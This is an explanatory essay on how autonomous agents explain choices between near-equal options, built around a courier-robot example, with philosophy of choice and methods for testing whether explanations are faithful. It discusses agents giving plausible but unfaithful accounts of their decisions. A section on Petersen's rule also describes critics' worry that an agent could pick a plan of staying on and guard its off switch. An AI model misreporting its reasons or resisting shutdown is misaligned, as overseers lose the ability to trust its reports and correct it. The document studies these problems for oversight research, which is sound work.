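# Autonomous Agents' Explanations of Their Own Decisions, and the Case of Equal Options

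## Explaining a choice that the options' merits do not settle

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. Examples include a delivery robot that plans its own route and a software assistant that searches the web and edits files for someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that do such work "with little to no human oversight". Nobody watches most of the steps, so the people in charge often depend on the agent's own account of what it did and why. That account is easy to assess when one option was plainly better, as when the agent booked a flight because it was cheaper. It is much harder to assess when the options were about equal, because their merits cannot explain why the agent chose one over the other.

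A courier robot can deliver a parcel by either of two routes. It estimates 19.5 minutes for route A and 20.0 for route B, so it sets off along A. Ten minutes later, it is behind schedule. It now estimates 12.0 more minutes if it stays on A and 11.6 if it switches to B, with an estimation error of one minute. It stays on A. When asked why, it replies, "The routes are effectively equal, so I kept my plan."

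The message sounds reasonable. But B is slightly ahead at this point, and a robot that always followed the lowest estimate would have turned off. Whatever kept this one on A, it was not A's speed. The message in fact makes three separate claims:

1. The two estimates differ by less than some threshold.
2. The robot has a rule for such cases, which is to keep the route it is already on.
3. That rule produced this action.

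Anyone with the numbers can check that the gap, 0.4 minutes, is less than one minute. An engineer may be able to check the robot's software for such a rule. The claim that the rule produced the action is harder to check, since a robot can have the rule, face a small gap and still stay on A because of something else.

That something else could be any of at least three things. One is a hidden preference for A. The formula that scores routes may include a bonus for streets the robot has driven before, which doesn't appear in the time estimates. Another is a default to the first-listed option. The planner may list A first, and the software may take the top entry unless there is a strong reason not to. The third is a general bias against switching, so strong that the robot would have stayed on A even if B had been three minutes faster. In that case the routes were close, but their closeness did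 not affect the robot's choice.

Any of these could produce the same action and the same message. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's decision into its beliefs about the current situation, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns beliefs and preferences into an action. The paper notes that faults in any of the three can look alike from outside but need different explanations and different repairs. The courier's time estimates are beliefs. A bonus for familiar streets is a preference, which can be fixed by changing the scoring formula. List order and reluctance belong to the mechanism, so no change to the scoring formula would remove them. Telling these causes apart takes experiments on the agent, such as reordering the list.

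### What "effectively equal" can mean

The robot's current route is the *incumbent option*, the one that an agent has already chosen or started on. How strong a reason the agent has to keep it depends on the kind of equality between the options.

In a *tie*, the agent values two options exactly equally, so any small improvement to one of them decides the choice. If route B became a second faster, B would win. The courier faces a *near-tie*, in which the estimated difference is smaller than a threshold. If B became a second faster here, its lead would grow from 24 seconds to 25, and the routes would still be nearly tied. Estimation error sets the courier's threshold, but the disadvantages of switching can set one too, since turning round takes time and other people may have arranged their work around the existing plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, accounts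 for the second of these disadvantages by penalizing the agent for each action in the plan that a revision changes.

Options can also be *incomparable*. Suppose A is quicker, B keeps the robot away from a crowded pavement, and the robot's instructions do not specify how many extra minutes avoiding the crowd is worth. The robot prefers neither route, and making A another half a minute quicker would not settle the choice. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. Martijn Boot's article *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* sets out the dispute. In its account, Joseph Raz holds that the options are incomparable and that reason cannot guide the choice between them, while Ruth Chang counts many of them as "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) argues that this relation is what makes hard choices hard.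 An overseer can use the practical difference between these cases and near-ties without settling that dispute. More precise timing could settle a near-tie, since one route probably is faster, but it would not help a robot that has no way to weigh minutes against crowds. Calling the routes "effectively equal" would misdescribe that robot's situation.

Philosophers call it *picking* when an agent takes one option even though no reason favours it over the others. A shopper who reaches for one of two identical soup cans is picking. The courier may have done something close to this at the start. A's lead was then half a minute, which meant very little if the estimates were as rough as they are now, and there was no existing plan to keep. The message includes a reason for staying on A but doesn't explain how A became the plan.

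The message appeals to a *tie rule*, which keeps the current option unless another is better by more than a set threshold. *Temporally-Sampled Efficiently Adaptive State Lattices for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation* (Menon, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-road robot that uses such a rule. The robot recomputes its route as its sensors fill in the map. Two routes that take about the same time can have very different shapes, so small map updates can switch the plan from one side of a clump of trees to the other. The planner therefore drops the previous route only when the new one would take over 5% less time. In one stretch of forest, the old route would have taken 48.70 seconds and the new one 48.24, about 1% less, so the planner kept the old route. In another, the times were 56.83 and 52.87 seconds, a difference of about 7%, so it switched. "The routes are effectively equal,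 so I kept my plan" would be an accurate explanation of the first decision.

That explanation would be false for a planner that behaves in much the same way. The robot planner in *FORTE* (2026) also keeps its previous path to avoid flipping back and forth, but it does so whenever the path's risk stays below a fixed limit, and it generates alternatives only when the risk exceeds that limit. When it keeps its path, it has compared no alternatives, so the true explanation would be that the old path was still safe enough. An observer who saw only the two vehicles' tracks would have trouble telling which explanation applied to which vehicle.

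### Why this and not that

When the overseer asks the courier why it stayed on A, the overseer is also asking why it did not take B. A question of the form "why this and not that?" is a *contrastive question*. The *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who says that every why-question is contrastive because it "has an implicit *rather than* built into it". The usual way to answer, which the framework illustrates with a vehicle that has driven down road A, is to imagine that the agent had chosen differently and look for what would have gone wrong. If another route would have taken longer, then the vehicle took road A to save time.

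The same procedure does not explain the courier robot's choice. The robot's best estimate is that the parcel would have arrived 24 seconds sooner if it had turned onto B, so there is no avoided harm to cite. A correct answer has to come from how the robot decides, because the routes themselves do not explain the choice.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation methods for robots, separates local questions, about a specific decision at a given time, from global ones, about how the robot makes decisions in general. The overseer asked a local question, but the courier's message cites a standing rule, which also applies to every other near-tie the robot meets. If the message is false, that is therefore easier to discover than if the courier had said "A was faster".

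### When the agent is a language model

A tie rule in a route planner is a line of code that an engineer can read. Many newer agents have no such line. They run on a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text. The model generates its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on all the text so far. The software selects one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model.

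The model produces actions in the same way. It writes a command in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The agent that Okcu and colleagues study is a simple example. It receives a small map drawn in text characters, writes out its reasoning, and then writes LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action is its *chain of thought*.

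A courier built like this would receive the two estimates and a note that it is on route A, then write some reasoning and a command to keep A. If the overseer later asks why, its reply is a *self-explanation*, an account of a decision given by the same system that made it. The model produces this reply token by token, as it did the command. The calculation that made "keep A" likelier than "switch to B" consists of numbers inside the model, and nothing in the procedure copies those numbers into the reply. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) doubts self-explanations largely on this ground, that the model generates them by the same process as its answers, without separate information about how that process ran. How far this holds in practice is an empirical question. In a near-tie, such as a probability of 52% for "keep" and 48% for "switch", the random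 draw settles the action, so chance is part of the true explanation.

### Faithful, plausible and post hoc

A *faithful explanation* names what actually caused the decision. A *plausible explanation* sounds convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two and argued that either can occur without the other. If the courier stayed on route A because of list order, then "I took A because it was at the top of the list" is faithful, even though it sounds like a malfunction. An overseer who judges by how explanations sound will instead accept "The routes are effectively equal, so I kept my plan," which sounds sensible but is unfaithful.

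Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the program reasoned. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it encourages unwarranted trust. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the program well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions. Their results can also vary between tasks and models.

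Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg urge their field to measure it that way. Suppose the tie rule mostly determined the choice, and a small bonus for familiar streets accounted for the rest. A message that mentions only the rule is incomplete, but much more faithful than one that mentions only the bonus.

An unfaithful explanation need not be a lie. People sometimes give, in apparent good faith, a reason that played no part in what they did. Psychologists call this *confabulation*. The term is also used when a machine gives a sincere-sounding reason that did not cause its decision, and it implies nothing about whether the machine intended to deceive.

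*Post hoc* is the term most likely to mislead. It means only that the explanation came after the decision, but people often use it as a polite word for "made up". *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that gives post hoc explanations. The agent carries out a mission with little or no interaction and answers questions about it afterwards. It draws its answers from a stored record of the states, actions and values it considered while planning, and its reasons for selecting one alternative over others. A courier designed this way would log the two estimates, the one-minute threshold and the fact that the tie rule fired. An explanation that it assembles from the log a week later is post hoc and can be entirely faithful.

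A log entry is a trace of the decision if the code that applies the tie rule also writes the entry. If a language model fills in a "reason" field instead, the entry is another self-explanation, only stored earlier. Recording an explanation early does not guarantee that it is faithful, since even a chain of thought written before the action may leave out what settled the choice.

### Why an overseer should care about 24 seconds

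An *overseer* is a person or system responsible for checking what an agent does and stopping or correcting it. Some overseers are systems because agents take too many steps for people to approve each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI-assisted oversight alongside approval checkpoints, live monitoring and review in batches. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that human overseers be able to, among other things, interpret the output correctly, override it and bring the system to a safe halt. Developers also want accurate reports. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, asks that Claude's visible reasoning "reflect the true, underlying reasoning that drives its final behavior".

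One reason to worry about a misreported choice that delays a parcel by only 24 seconds is that an agent that misreports small choices may also misreport large ones. Small choices also accumulate. The Singapore document describes a system in which agents earn looser approval requirements by demonstrating reliability, and people could easily mistake a long run of sensible-sounding explanations for such a demonstration. But the inference from small choices to large ones is weaker than it looks. In a near-tie, an agent has no difference in merit to report, so it may give stock reasons there and accurate ones where the merits decide. Accurate reports on near-ties also would not prove that the same agent reports accurately when it has something to hide.

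A firmer reason is prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. An overseer who knows that the courier follows a tie rule with a one-minute threshold can predict that, with A at 12.0 minutes, it will turn off as soon as the estimate for B drops below 11.0. If the true cause is a general reluctance to switch, that prediction will fail, and the overseer may keep waiting for the turn while the robot sits behind a closed road. The courier's message would not support the calculation even if all three of its claims were true, because "effectively equal" does not specify how large a gap the robot would still ignore.

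## When an earlier choice is a reason to keep it

The courier robot gives an earlier choice as its reason for a later one. An explanation can be faithful only if there is something for it to report, so it helps to ask first what a true reply could be. If an existing plan never counts in favour of anything, the robot can truthfully cite only chance, list order or quirks of the software. Philosophers of action and decision theorists, who study choice mathematically, have long argued about whether a plan can count this way, mostly with people in mind.

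### Picking and choosing

Leibniz held that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", because a choice needs a reason. Edna Ullmann-Margalit quotes the line in *Opting* (1985) and more or less accepts it as a remark about the word "choice". Most later discussion of what people do instead comes from *Picking and Choosing* (1977), which she wrote with Sidney Morgenbesser. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes its definition, on which people choose between options when their taking one is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". When their preferences are symmetrical, they pick, as a guest does when taking one sweet from a bowl of identical ones, in Ullmann-Margalit's example. Picking is defined by the balance of reasons, so people can also pick when a great deal is at stake.

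Something still causes the guest to take one particular sweet. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, says that the picker falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. People sometimes set up such a process on purpose by tossing a coin or, in an example from Kay's *When Reasons Run Out*, by resolving to take whichever ice cream is newest or furthest to the left. They do this to decide quickly and with little effort, not because they think the leftmost flavour tastes best. Any difference between the tubs would work for this purpose.

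Taking the first option on the list is therefore a reasonable way to choose between equal options, even though it looked like a malfunction when it turned up as a hidden cause of the courier's behaviour. "Nothing favoured either route, and A was first on the list" would be both a faithful explanation and a good one.

However, a choice made without judging which option is best isn't always a random pick. *The Act of Choice* argues that people often have to choose because they cannot work out what is best, and that they frequently use abilities in choosing that a random pick would not. An experienced driver who can't say why one road seemed better may have noticed something about it, so "I had no reason" can also be an unfaithful explanation.

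### Why A, and why A rather than B

Joseph Raz thought that people are in something like the guest's position most of the time. He argued that reasons in ordinary life make several options eligible without supporting any one over the others, and people then do whichever one they feel like doing. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, sets out Raz's dispute with rationalists. A rationalist, in Raz's sense, says that people who cannot explain why they did A rather than B cannot explain why they did A at all, so their own action ought to baffle them. Raz replies that reasons explain part of the action. The rest is explained by the will, which includes wants that no reason requires anyone to have.

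Bridges thinks both sides wrongly assume that a complete explanation has to be contrastive, meaning that it must say why one option was chosen over another. Bridges once baked a cake to thank a neighbour, knowing that a bottle of wine would have done just as well. The wish to thank the neighbour explains the cake, and there may be no further reason why Bridges didn't choose wine. Whether an explanation is complete depends on what the person asking didn't understand. If a friend asks why someone drove downtown, "to get a haircut" may be enough. The friend may instead want to know why they didn't take the train, or the explanation may extend to the mayor's transport budget.

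This seems right about cakes, but it does not excuse the courier robot's reply. "To deliver the parcel" fully explains why the robot is on route A, but the overseer asked why it did not turn onto B, and the robot answered that question by citing a rule for close cases. Software behavior also always has some causal explanation, even if it is only that a random draw came up one way. Leibniz believed the same about people, though he allowed that perhaps only God and the angels could know the causes. An engineer with the robot's code and logs is better placed to find the causes of its choice.

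### Testing for a tie

The small-improvement argument, as Ruth Chang calls it in *Hard Choices*, tests whether two options are "effectively equal." It assumes that if two things are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other. Suppose someone finds that neither a slice of apple pie nor a bowl of lemon sorbet tastes better than the other. Adding whipped cream makes the pie taste better, but they may still not find the pie with cream better than the sorbet. In that case, the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good, because if they had been, the pie with cream would have tasted better than the sorbet.

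Chang uses taste as the example to rule out the possibility that the eater simply hasn't noticed which dessert is better, since people are normally the authority on what tastes better to them at the moment. If the improvement seems too slight to notice, a second dollop and some cinnamon would make it bigger. Chang traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and notes that the statistician Leonard Savage had used related premises twenty years earlier as a behavioural test to tell preference from indifference.

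A larger improvement can also distinguish incomparable options from a near-tie. The courier ignores differences of up to a minute, so making B a few seconds faster would not tell the two cases apart. Suppose a road reopens and B becomes three minutes faster, taking 8.6 minutes to A's 12.0. A robot that compares the options only by time will now switch to B. A robot that also considers crowds, and has no exchange rate between crowds and minutes, may still have no preference.

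Suppose the robot scores each route for speed and for distance from crowds, with higher scores better. Route A scores (10, 2) and route B scores (2, 10). Suppose also that one route is better than another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Then neither A nor B is better. An improved version of A, called A+, scores (11, 2). It beats A but not B, because B is still further from the crowds. A and B are therefore incomparable, but that depends on the rule as well as the scores. If the robot added the two scores instead, A and B would tie at 12 and A+ would win with 13.

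Chang also thinks the correct response differs between the cases. When options are equally good, a rational agent can pick one because it has concluded that they are equal. When they are incomparable, the agent has no conclusion to act on and can only "plump" for one, which Chang does not regard as an exercise of reason. When they are on a par, the fourth relation Chang defends, the agent can do more, and what it can do bears directly on whether an earlier choice can matter. Whichever view is right, a robot with no exchange rate can truthfully say "neither route was better overall".

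### The cost of thinking again

So far, an agent picking between equal options has no more reason to keep its current route than to change it. The best-known argument for keeping it comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, and starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes plans as settling practical questions in advance and filtering the solutions a person goes on to consider. Someone who has planned the weekend's meals can walk past the music shop without considering whether to go in.

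Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes a model of how settled intentions affect planning, which engineers later borrowed for software agents. By default, a planner ignores any option that conflicts with a settled intention, but a sufficiently striking option can override the default. Cariani's example is someone who has booked trains and a hotel to see a musical in New York, and then learns that a favourite artist is playing near home on the same dates. That may be enough to make them reconsider, which means reopening the question. They may think it over and still go to New York, in which case they have reconsidered the plan without revising it.

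The check that decides when to reopen a question has to take less effort than thinking the question through. Otherwise the agent might as well start from scratch every time. Cariani points out that the check must therefore be imperfect, because a quick check that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. An agent of this kind will sometimes stick to a plan that it would have dropped on reflection, even when it is working as designed.

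This argument doesn't defend the courier well, though, because it gives an agent a reason not to compare options, and the courier has already done most of that work by the time it has estimates of 12.0 and 11.6 minutes. A robot that kept to A because looking at B was too much trouble could not truthfully report that the routes were effectively equal, because it would not know. The courier can still avoid measuring more precisely, and avoid turning round again in five minutes when the estimates swap places.

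Bratman does not justify keeping plans by such savings alone. An agent may benefit from being the sort that keeps its plans, yet on this street, with both numbers known, it might lose nothing by abandoning the plan once. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman says that the practical benefits of planning do not fully explain why its norms have force "in the particular case", and adds an appeal to self-governance. An agent that keeps dropping its intentions is not governing its own conduct over time. It is hard to say how that applies to a delivery robot. But the robot's designer has less need of this appeal, because the designer is choosing a rule for thousands of trips rather than deciding a single turn, and practical benefits are the right basis for choosing a rule.

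### Whether a decision can create a reason

Philosophers have a standard objection to treating any of this as a reason to stay on A, called the bootstrapping objection. If deciding to do something gave a person a reason to do it, people could create reasons out of nothing. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, argues that a decision could then make an action mandatory that had no justification before. Suppose a bug sends the courier off along the worst route in the city. It would be absurd to say the robot has a new reason to continue merely because that route is now its plan.

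Anyone who accepts the objection still has to explain what intentions do. Broome's answer is that they impose requirements of consistency. An agent that intends to deliver by route A, and believes that this means crossing the bridge, must intend to cross the bridge. The requirement is strict, but it concerns only how the agent's attitudes fit together, and it doesn't make route A any more worth taking. It also doesn't hold the agent to the plan, because on Broome's view an agent may repudiate an intention without having a reason to. This view avoids bootstrapping entirely, but it leaves an agent facing incomparable options free to change its mind repeatedly, which can leave it worse off.

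Chang, by contrast, holds that the will can create reasons, within limits. Someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy that are on a par can put themselves behind the financial security of law. Chang calls this a commitment and says that it makes financial security count for more than before, so the person may then have most reason to become a lawyer. Chang sees no danger of bootstrapping, because a commitment can create reasons only where the ordinary reasons have failed to settle the matter, and so cannot give anyone a reason for murder.

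Even if Chang is right, this supports the incumbent less than it first appears to. A person can withdraw a commitment in Chang's sense the next moment. Chang also insists that a commitment is not a plan or a policy, so a line of code that keeps the current route would not count. People who do not commit can *drift*, or take an option without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the path of least resistance. Chang considers drifting rational too. If the courier is doing either, it is drifting.

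A less ambitious reply is that decisions change the facts. Once the robot has announced route A, the recipient may be waiting at the east door, which is an ordinary reason to go there. The announcement helped create this reason, but nobody has to believe that willing something makes it worthwhile. When there is such a fact, a good explanation should mention it, since an overseer can check it.

The bootstrapping objection seems to succeed against the bare claim that having chosen A counts in A's favour, but it does not apply to a rule that someone adopted for its effects. An agent can truthfully give "A was already my plan" as a reason if it means "I follow a rule of keeping my plan in cases like this". The rule can be a good one even though the plan has no special merit.

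### What keeping the incumbent saves and costs

The economist Truman Bewley made such a rule precise in a theory of people who cannot put exact probabilities on what will happen, and so leave many pairs of options unranked. His *inertia assumption* is that they abandon the status quo only for something they strictly prefer.

To see why this matters, add a fourth route, A−, to the three above. It is route A with some time wasted, and it scores (9, 2). The courier is on A and can switch to B. If it does, it can later switch to A−, which means turning back and rejoining A further behind schedule. Suppose the courier switches freely whenever the new option is not worse than its current one. B is not worse than A, so it may switch. A− is not worse than B, since 9 is more than 2, so it may switch again. It has now gone from (10, 2) to (9, 2) and gained nothing in return, though its own standards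 permitted each switch. Decision theorists call such a sequence a *money pump*, because a trader could charge the agent for every swap.

An agent that follows Bewley's assumption never starts. It does not strictly prefer B to A, so it stays where it is.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* gives an argument that shows how unusual this reason for staying is. Adapted to the robot's scores, it uses two cases and adds an option, B+, which scores (2, 11). In the first case, the robot turns down A+ to take B, and can then swap B for A. In the second, it turns down B+ to take A, and can then swap A for B. To avoid finishing with something worse than it turned down, it has to keep B in the first case and A in the second. No fixed preference between A and B produces both answers, but the rule "keep what you have" does. A and B have the same scores in both cases, so the difference has to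 come from the robot's earlier choice.

The paper instead holds that a rational choice should depend only on the options now available, and that letting rejected options influence it is the sunk-cost fallacy. It therefore accepts that an agent can go from A to B to A− without being any less rational. That may be right, but the robot's owner will care more about the wasted time than about whether the word "irrational" applies, and a rule that takes earlier choices into account prevents the waste.

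Inertia can also keep the robot from reaching a better option. If switching to B led to a junction from which the robot could reach A+, a faster version of its original route, then going from A to B to A+ would raise its scores from (10, 2) to (11, 2). But the robot does not strictly prefer B to A, so it would stay on A.

*Dynamic Strong Maximality*, a rule proposed by the decision theorist Sami Petersen, avoids both losses by comparing whole plans instead of next steps. At the start, the agent rules out any plan if it prefers another available one. It also rules out any plan that it values exactly as highly as one it has already ruled out, though this never happens in this example. It may follow any plan that is left. Later, it repeats the process with the plans that are still open. If two plans survive and the agent had previously ruled out only one of them, it drops that one.

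In the case with A−, the three plans end in A, B and A−. The robot rules out the plan ending in A−, because A beats A−, and may follow either of the others. Suppose it switches to B. When it can then take A−, neither B nor A− beats the other, and A is no longer available. Because the robot ruled out A− at the start but not B, it keeps B. In the case with A+, the plans end in A, B and A+. The robot rules out staying on A, because A+ beats it. It has to switch to B, and from there it may stay or go on to A+.

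| How the agent decides | Possible results when B leads to A− | Possible results when B leads to A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Switches freely unless the new option is worse | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Switches only to something it strictly prefers | A | A |
| Follows Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ |

Petersen proves that an agent using the rule never follows a plan that is worse than another available plan, and extends the result to cases where the agent has only probabilities for what it will encounter. The rule cannot help a robot that does not know the junction exists. Such a robot might miss A+ even if it could rank every pair of routes.

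Dynamic Strong Maximality often permits more than one plan without determining which to follow. A tie rule could be added as a last step, so that the robot keeps its current plan if that plan is permitted. The robot would stay on A with A− in prospect, but not with A+ in prospect, because staying on A would not be permitted in that case. A robot built like this could say "no available plan was better, so I kept mine", which is a stronger claim than that B was no better than A.

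### When a pick looks like a preference

Petersen developed the rule for a proposal to build AI agents that do not resist being switched off. Such an agent would have no preference between being switched off and carrying on, so it would have no reason to spend effort on bringing about either. Critics have objected that the rule may undo this in practice, because once the agent has picked a plan, it carries the plan out and behaves as if it had preferred that plan all along. If the agent happened to pick a plan in which it stays on, and then guarded its off switch, the fact that it could equally well have picked another plan would not reassure anyone. The critics also point to cases like the one with A+, where the robot reliably gives up A for B at the first step even though it ranks neither above the other.

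Petersen replies that an agent can do something its preferences don't require. Imagine a mule that is hungry and thirsty, cannot compare hay with water, and has some of each five metres away in different directions. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there. But it does not prefer hay, and tomorrow it may walk to the water. Treating a pick as part of a complete ranking also leads to bad predictions. Suppose an observer sees the robot sometimes take A+ and sometimes B when A is also on offer, and concludes that it values A+ and B equally. Since B+ is better than B, the observer will expect the robot to take B+ over A+ every time, but a robot that cannot compare the two kinds of route may still take A+.

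Theorems also limit how far the agent's preferences can appear to become complete. If the agent discovers new ways to reach known options, its choices remain as open as they were. If it discovers new options, some choices can close, but Petersen shows that at least one option from each group of mutually comparable options stays open. The proof assumes that each option belongs to exactly one such group. A route that scored (1, 1) would break this assumption, since it is comparable with both A and B, which are not comparable with each other. On the off switch, Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans is not enough and that the proposal depends on further conditions.

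The critics are describing what an agent does on one run, and Petersen what it could have done on others, but an overseer usually sees only the one run. Suppose the courier passes six turnings onto B and stays on A each time. It may prefer A, it may be following a tie rule that would have kept it on B if it had started there, or it may be carrying out a plan it picked arbitrarily at the depot. The six decisions look the same in all three cases, and the message that comes with them might too. Starting the courier on B would help to distinguish the first two cases, because of those two, only a courier that prefers A would switch when it got the chance.

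## What would make the stated reason the actual cause

If the courier stayed on A only because of list order, its tie rule was a good reason to stay but had no effect on the choice. People can be in the same position, and the usual philosophical treatment comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

### Having a reason and acting on it

*Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that when Davidson wrote, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Some held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern, without reference to causes. Davidson thought this left something out. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, quotes his central point that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". In one of Davidson's examples, a person poisons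 Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Either wish would make sense of the poisoning. If the person acted only on the second, Davidson holds that this is so because the second wish caused the act and the first did not.

Davidson's main argument for treating reasons as causes is that nothing else seems able to account for the word "because". *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* disputes this, arguing that causes explain why someone acted on one reason and not another only if we add that some reasons move people more strongly, and that philosophers who deny that reasons are causes can add this too. The dispute matters less for the courier, because the strength of a factor is a number of minutes in a scoring formula, and nobody doubts that the formula has effects.

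Being a cause is not quite enough, however. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His wish caused this, but he did not let go on purpose. Speaks notes that the theory must therefore say that reasons cause actions "in the right way", and that this is hard to explain.

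The courier robot could go wrong in the same way as the climber. Suppose close estimates make its planner run extra comparisons, and the robot drives past the turning before they finish. The closeness of the routes caused it to stay on A, but its tie rule never ran. The message is faithful only if the rule uses the small gap between the estimates and the record of the current route, and its output determines the action.

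### The machine-learning definition

The machine-learning definition of a faithful explanation makes a similar demand with less philosophy. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg conceded that it leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. Researchers had filled the gap with tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg traced to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
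- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

The last of these allows a simple experiment called erasure, in which the researcher deletes the part of the input that the explanation cites and checks whether the decision changes.

"Faithful" also has two senses in this literature. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) separates *explanatory* faithfulness, where an explanation describes how the model decided, from *causal* faithfulness, where the decision depended on the reasoning text itself. Only text that a model writes before it answers can be causally faithful. The courier sends its message after passing the turning, so the message can be faithful only in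 the explanatory sense.

### Four tests for the courier's message

An engineer who can rerun the decision can change one thing at a time and see which route the robot takes. Four changes bear on "the routes are effectively equal, so I kept my plan":

1. Start the robot on B, with the same estimates.
2. Make B much faster, so that its lead is far outside the threshold.
3. List B first, or swap the two routes' names.
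4. Delete the record that the robot had chosen A, but leave it where it is on the road.

The predictions depend on how strong each rival cause is, so suppose that the tie rule has a threshold of one minute and the hidden preference for A is a two-minute bonus. Suppose also that a robot that defaults to the first-listed route takes another only if it is estimated to be more than two minutes faster, and that a robot with a general reluctance to switch does so only for an estimated lead of more than five minutes. When it has no record of a current route, a robot that follows the tie rule or is merely reluctant to switch takes the route with the lower estimate.

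| Change | Tie rule | Hidden preference for A | First-listed default | General reluctance to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (A 12.0 minutes, B 11.6) | Stays on A | Stays on A | Stays on A | Stays on A |
| Start on B | Stays on B | Switches to A | Switches to A | Stays on B |
| Make B three minutes faster than A | Switches to B | Switches to B | Switches to B | Stays on A |
| List B first | Stays on A | Stays on A | Switches to B | Stays on A |
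| Delete the record of the choice | Takes B | Takes A | Takes A | Takes B |

The table follows from the definitions of the four causes and is not a published result. No single test can distinguish all four, but the tests together can, because each column is different.

Deleting the record is useful for causes outside the table, even though it divides the four causes in the table the same way as starting on B. For example, the robot that drives past its turning while the planner is busy behaves the same as the tie-rule robot in the first three tests. When the record is deleted, the tie-rule robot turns onto B, but the other robot still misses the turning.

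The reluctant robot in effect follows a tie rule with a threshold of five minutes. Its message is false because nobody would call a four-minute difference "effectively equal". The engineer can find each robot's actual threshold by lowering the estimate for B in small steps. The courier should switch to B just below 11.0 minutes, the robots with a bonus or a list default just below 10.0, and the reluctant one just below 7.0. The engineer can also check whether estimation error sets the threshold, as the courier's designers intended. If it does, better sensors that halve the error should make the robot switch at 11.5. If the robot still waits for 11.0, its threshold is fixed and happened to match the error.

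Swapping the routes' names is a separate experiment from changing their order, because an engineer who changes both at once will not know which one mattered. When only the names are swapped, an agent that chose a route because of a bonus for familiar streets will choose the same route again, while one that chose it because it was labeled A will switch to the other route.

The tests can also miss a cause when there are two. Suppose the software moves the robot off A only if both the tie rule and the list order permit it. Listing B first has no effect because the tie rule still keeps the robot on A, and deleting the record has no effect because the list order still keeps it there. Each test makes the cause it removes seem irrelevant, and only making both changes together moves the robot. The assumption that parts of the input contribute independently is false here. Each cause was sufficient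 in the original decision, so a message that cites only the tie rule is true but incomplete.

Testing a language model takes more runs and more controls. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can answer the same input differently each time, and that removing a comma can change its output. One run with B listed first therefore shows very little. The tester has to repeat each version many times and also try a change that should make no difference, such as an extra space, to see how often the answer changes anyway. Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that asking for an explanation can affect the decision, so the tester needs to compare these results with the courier's choices when nobody asks for one.

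### Counting what the explanation mentions

The four tests suit one message about one kind of decision. Researchers grade a model's explanations in general by making many small changes to its input and counting the results. Siegel and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into a question and run the model on both versions. They record whether the answer changed and whether the explanation of the new answer mentions the inserted word.

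In one example, a model reads about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and has to say whether the text implies that the man is outdoors. It first gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text leaves this open. When the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", it gave a 93.8% probability to the answer that he is outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping but not the word that had changed its answer.

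Their measure is the *phi-CCT*, short for phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test. It is the correlation, over many such changes, between whether a change altered the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose that 100 changes come out like this:

| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The change altered the decision | 30 | 20 |
| The change did not alter the decision | 10 | 40 |

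Multiply the two counts where influence and mention agree, subtract the product of the two where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

A score of 1 means that the explanations mention exactly the changes that mattered, and 0 means that mentions carry no information about influence.

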